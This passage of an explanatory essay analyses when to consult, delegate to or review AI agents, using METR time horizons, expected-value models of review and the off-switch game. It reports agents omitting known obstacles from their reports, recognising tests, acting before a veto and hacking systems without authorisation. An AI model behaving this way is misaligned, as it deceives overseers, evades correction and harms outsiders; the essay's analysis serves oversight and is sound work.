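These results show that a principal can't assume consultation will be at least as good as delegation in practice. Consultation was 4 percentage points worse than delegation for fake hotel reviews and 17 points better for birds. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem describes what a principal can achieve with advice.

A principal who doesn't know which of these situations they are in can still compare the two risks. If *c* is their credence that the task is like identifying birds, consulting is better than delegating when 17*c* > 4(1 − *c*), or *c* > 4/21 (about 19%). So a principal who thinks they might well be better than the AI system has a good reason to consult it if reading the advice takes little effort, while one who is almost certainly worse should delegate.

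The balance also depends on how serious the errors are, but most of the experiments measured a single quantity, such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may be worthwhile when they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI system is more accurate on average. The earlier inspection example, in which some errors were worse than others, was a case of this kind.

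Feedback can help people get closer to the result the theorem guarantees. In the coloured-dots experiment described earlier, people learned the right answer after every round and made good use of the AI assistant's stated confidence.

When feedback is slow, the principal can write down their own judgement before reading the AI system's advice, then combine the two with a fixed formula. This avoids inconsistent weighting, and the formula can account for shared evidence if past cases show how often the principal and the AI system make the same mistakes. To test this method, the principal has to score four things on the same cases: their own first judgements, the AI system's answers, their decisions after reading its advice, and the formula's answers.

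## Handing whole tasks to AI agents

An AI agent may work for hours between receiving an instruction and returning a result, and take hundreds of steps that nobody sees in time to change. Longer tasks are more likely to fail because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so a principal can't work out their success rate on long tasks from their success rate on short ones, and someone has to measure it directly.

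### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It describes how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

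METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find the human time for most of them, it pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic regression to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. The chance of success *p* therefore depends on the task's length *t* as follows:

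*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*H* / *t*)ᵝ

Here *H* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Any two points on the curve determine both.

One example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the 50% horizon is 4 times the 80% horizon, so β is 1. The model's chance of success on a task of *t* hours is then 16 / (16 + *t*).

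| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

If the 80% horizon were three hours instead of four, the chance of success would be 91% on a one-hour task and 64% on an eight-hour task.

A principal needs both the 50% and 80% horizons, because models with similar 50% horizons can differ widely in how often they succeed at shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The model's curve gives it a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, while a model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 1 would have an 83% chance.

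### How precise the horizons are

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these figures. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to find the model's limit, and the best models failed few of the tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound.

Uncertainty was already large below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If β is 1, that interval implies a chance of success on an eight-hour task between 38% and 89%.

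The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more certain than the horizons themselves, though a principal needs the horizons to decide whether to hand over a particular task.

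METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If its 50% horizon were a 40-hour working week and β were again 1, GPT-6 Astra would complete 83% of eight-hour tasks. But the working-week and doubling figures are second-hand, and Faisal gives no 80% horizon from which to calculate β.

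Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The curve fitted for Claude Mythos Preview implies horizons of about 51 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. But METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A principal who needs 99% reliability therefore shouldn't rely on the curve's 10-minute estimate.

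A 50% chance of success at a given task length is also an average across tasks, and an agent may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

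This limits how much a principal can gain by trying again. If every attempt were a coin flip, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest are coin flips, three attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 62.5%, even when the principal can recognise a successful result. But a principal who often delegates the same kind of task can learn from a few trials whether the agent can do it.

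### From test tasks to ordinary work

Test results are a doubtful guide to how any AI system will perform in use, and there are more reasons to doubt them for long tasks. METR describes its test tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. It found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

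The November update included more direct tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of these designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without help. The table compares these figures with the curve for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

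| Human time | OpenAI's agents, March 2026 | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 80–89% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 67–80% |

A curve through the middle of the two October ranges, on a logarithmic scale, gives 50% success on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam, who also allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, estimates 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. Two points are too few to determine the curve so far below the shortest task, so the agreement with Naam may be partly luck.

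Part of the gap comes from how people measure the time a task takes a human. METR's testers start with little or no knowledge of the project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee much less. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. He puts the whole gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, comparing their figures with horizons he estimates from general capability scores.

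Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A principal who used the average success rate for all three would delegate too little of the monitoring and probably too much of the coding.

These differences make the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks and the rest were the most difficult coding tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no change in the agents.

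### The value of delegation with review

Like an accuracy rate, a success rate doesn't show how much harm the failures do. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, as METR acknowledges. At work, a failure can do far more harm than a success does good, especially if nobody notices it.

Let *B* be the gain from a success, *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, *d* the share of failures that a reviewer catches in time, and *k* the cost of checking. If a failure costs nothing once the reviewer has stopped it, delegating is worth

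*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *k*.

Suppose 90% of an agent's actions gain 10 each and the other 10% lose 200 each. Without review, delegating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 per action, so the principal should not use the agent. With free review that catches a fraction *d* of failures, delegating is worth 9 − 20 × (1 − *d*) per action. It breaks even if the reviewer catches 55% of failures and is worth 8 per action if the reviewer catches 95%.

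The check has to come before the harm, so reviews like the weekly ones in the Utah acne pilot may be too late.

A task is worth delegating without review only if the agent's odds of success are at least *L* / *B*, which here means 20 to 1, or a success rate of 95.2%. Combining this condition with the curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives the longest task worth delegating.

| Share of failures caught, at no cost | Longest task worth delegating |
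|---|---|
| 0% | 48 minutes |
| 55% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 16 hours |

For this principal, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is useful without review only on tasks of up to 48 minutes. The calculation assumes that the ratio of gains to losses is the same for tasks of any length, and that long results are as easy to check as short ones. If reviewers catch fewer failures in long tasks, the limits with and without review will be closer together.

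The value of a check depends on what the principal would do without it. Catching 95% of failures avoids an average loss of 19 per action, but the check is worth at most 8, because the principal wouldn't delegate without it. A more reliable agent leaves less reason to spend heavily on review. If the agent succeeded 99% of the time, delegating without review would be worth 7.9, and the same check would add only 1.9.

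### Whether to keep a veto

Review is useful only if the reviewer can stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent's decision about whether to let a person stop it. In the model, the agent is a robot that is unsure how much a person would value an action. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off or let it proceed.

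Let *U* be the action's value to the person, and π(*U*) the probability that the person lets the robot proceed when the value is *U*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for an expected value. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting immediately or switching itself off.

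In the example, acting immediately is worth −11, so the best choice without review is worth 0. If the person lets every good action proceed and stops 95% of the bad ones, waiting for review is worth 8. This is also the most the principal should pay for the review, since both calculations compare review with the best choice without it.

A person who always judges correctly allows the action if and only if its utility, *U*, is positive. By Good's theorem, waiting for that person's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, because the decision gives the robot evidence about the action and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it. The evidence is useful only if the robot is unsure whether the action is good.

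Real reviewers also block good actions. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time, and the reviewer catches 95% of failures but blocks a quarter of the good actions. Delegating is then worth 0.99 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 200 = 7.3 with the veto and 7.9 without it. The veto is worth keeping only if the reviewer blocks fewer than about 19% of good actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* similarly concludes that a robot has less incentive to let people switch it off if it is too certain about what they want and knows that they are irrational.

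But principals are rarely certain that an agent is right 99% of the time. Suppose they are 80% confident in that figure and think there is a 20% chance that the agent is right only half the time. Without a veto, delegating is worth 0.8 × 7.9 − 0.2 × 95 = −12.7. With the same clumsy reviewer, it is worth about 5.6. So a reviewer can be well worth having when the agent's accuracy is uncertain, even if that reviewer would lower the value of an agent known to be accurate.

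The game doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect a veto, even one held by a perfect judge. The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected value, has a precise credence in each possible value of *U*, and expects the person's decision to reflect what they really want. An agent with imprecise credences may want to avoid free evidence, so it could prefer to act before anyone could stop it. An agent that expected the person to decide in ignorance, or that wanted something else, could also prefer to act first.

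### How much output is left after checking

Delegation also takes time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take 45 minutes. Suppose also that the check reveals every failure, and that after a failure the researcher has to do the whole task. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, trying it first takes the researcher 0.75 + (1 − *p*) × 3 hours on average, which saves time only if *p* is more than 25%.

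On tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23% unaided in March, just below this threshold, and 46% in October, well above it. At the October rate, the researcher would need 2 hours 22 minutes on average. That saves 38 minutes, only about a fifth of the time, even though the agent does almost half of such tasks. The saving would be larger if failed attempts contained something useful, and smaller if the check missed some failures.

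Checks miss some failures. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so OpenAI's agents often require close supervision. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account is especially likely to miss such mistakes. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

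Such omissions could make delegating less valuable even if the agent fails no more often. In the earlier example, where each failure loses 200, suppose a reviewer catches every failure that the agent reports and 30% of the others. If the agent reports 80% of its failures, the reviewer catches 86% in total and delegating is worth 6.2. If it reports only 60%, the reviewer catches 72% and delegating is worth 3.4.

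METR has tried to compare people and agents on total cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and allowed each run up to $10,000. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it calls that figure very uncertain.

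The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. A principal who skipped this verification would have paid for improvements that didn't exist. The competition is a narrow test. The agents also started from a program that people had already improved many times, so the remaining gains were probably hard to find.

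An organisation's output doesn't necessarily rise as much as its staff's individual productivity. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

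According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the staff estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and partly because speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. For example, if agents made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast.

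Even the lower figure isn't purely an effect of delegation. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty, while Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR also learned that most of the work used AI as an assistant, not an autonomous researcher, so the result is better evidence about working with AI than about handing over whole tasks.

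OpenAI draws a similar boundary. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems. The 35% success rate a month later on tasks of four to eight hours suggests that the intern still needs help with most tasks that take even a day.

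### Actions beyond what the principal authorised

An agent can also do something that nobody permitted, such as entering a computer system it has no right to use. If it still completes its task correctly, the action doesn't lower its success rate, and a reviewer who sees only the finished work may approve it.

The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents by autonomous AI agents in 2026. OpenAI reports that its safety and alignment research effort grew more quickly after it responded to one of them, the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of incidents shows that they occur, but calculating how often would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without incident.

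Unauthorised actions by an agent need a separate term in the calculation because they are rare, harmful and hard to detect from the result. Let *u* be the chance per task of an unauthorised action that review doesn't prevent, and *X* the harm it causes. The principal should subtract *uX* from the value of delegating.

Suppose reviewed delegation is worth 8 units per task before accounting for unauthorised actions, and each such action would do 100,000 units of harm. Delegating is then worthwhile only if unauthorised actions occur in fewer than one task in 12,500. A principal who starts with a uniform prior over this rate and relies only on their own experience would need to see almost 12,500 tasks without an unauthorised action before their estimate fell that low. After 1,000 such tasks, the expected harm would still be about 100 units per task.

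A uniform prior is too pessimistic about an agent that many other people have used safely for similar work, so shared records of both incidents and ordinary use would be valuable. Clean test results are weaker evidence if the agent can recognise a test, and thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

The principal can also reduce the possible harm by limiting what the agent can access. In the example, suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, so the expected harm is 10 per task and delegating is worth −2. Removing the agent's access to outside systems might lower its success rate from 90% to 80%, but also lower the possible harm from 100,000 to 1,000. With a reviewer who catches 95% of ordinary failures, delegating is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 − 0.1 = 5.9, even though the agent fails more often.

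Much of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the delegation, such as the owners of a system that an agent breaks into. If outsiders bear 90% of the 100,000 loss, a principal who counts only their own share will accept up to one unauthorised action in 1,250 tasks. That is ten times the break-even rate when everyone's losses are counted.
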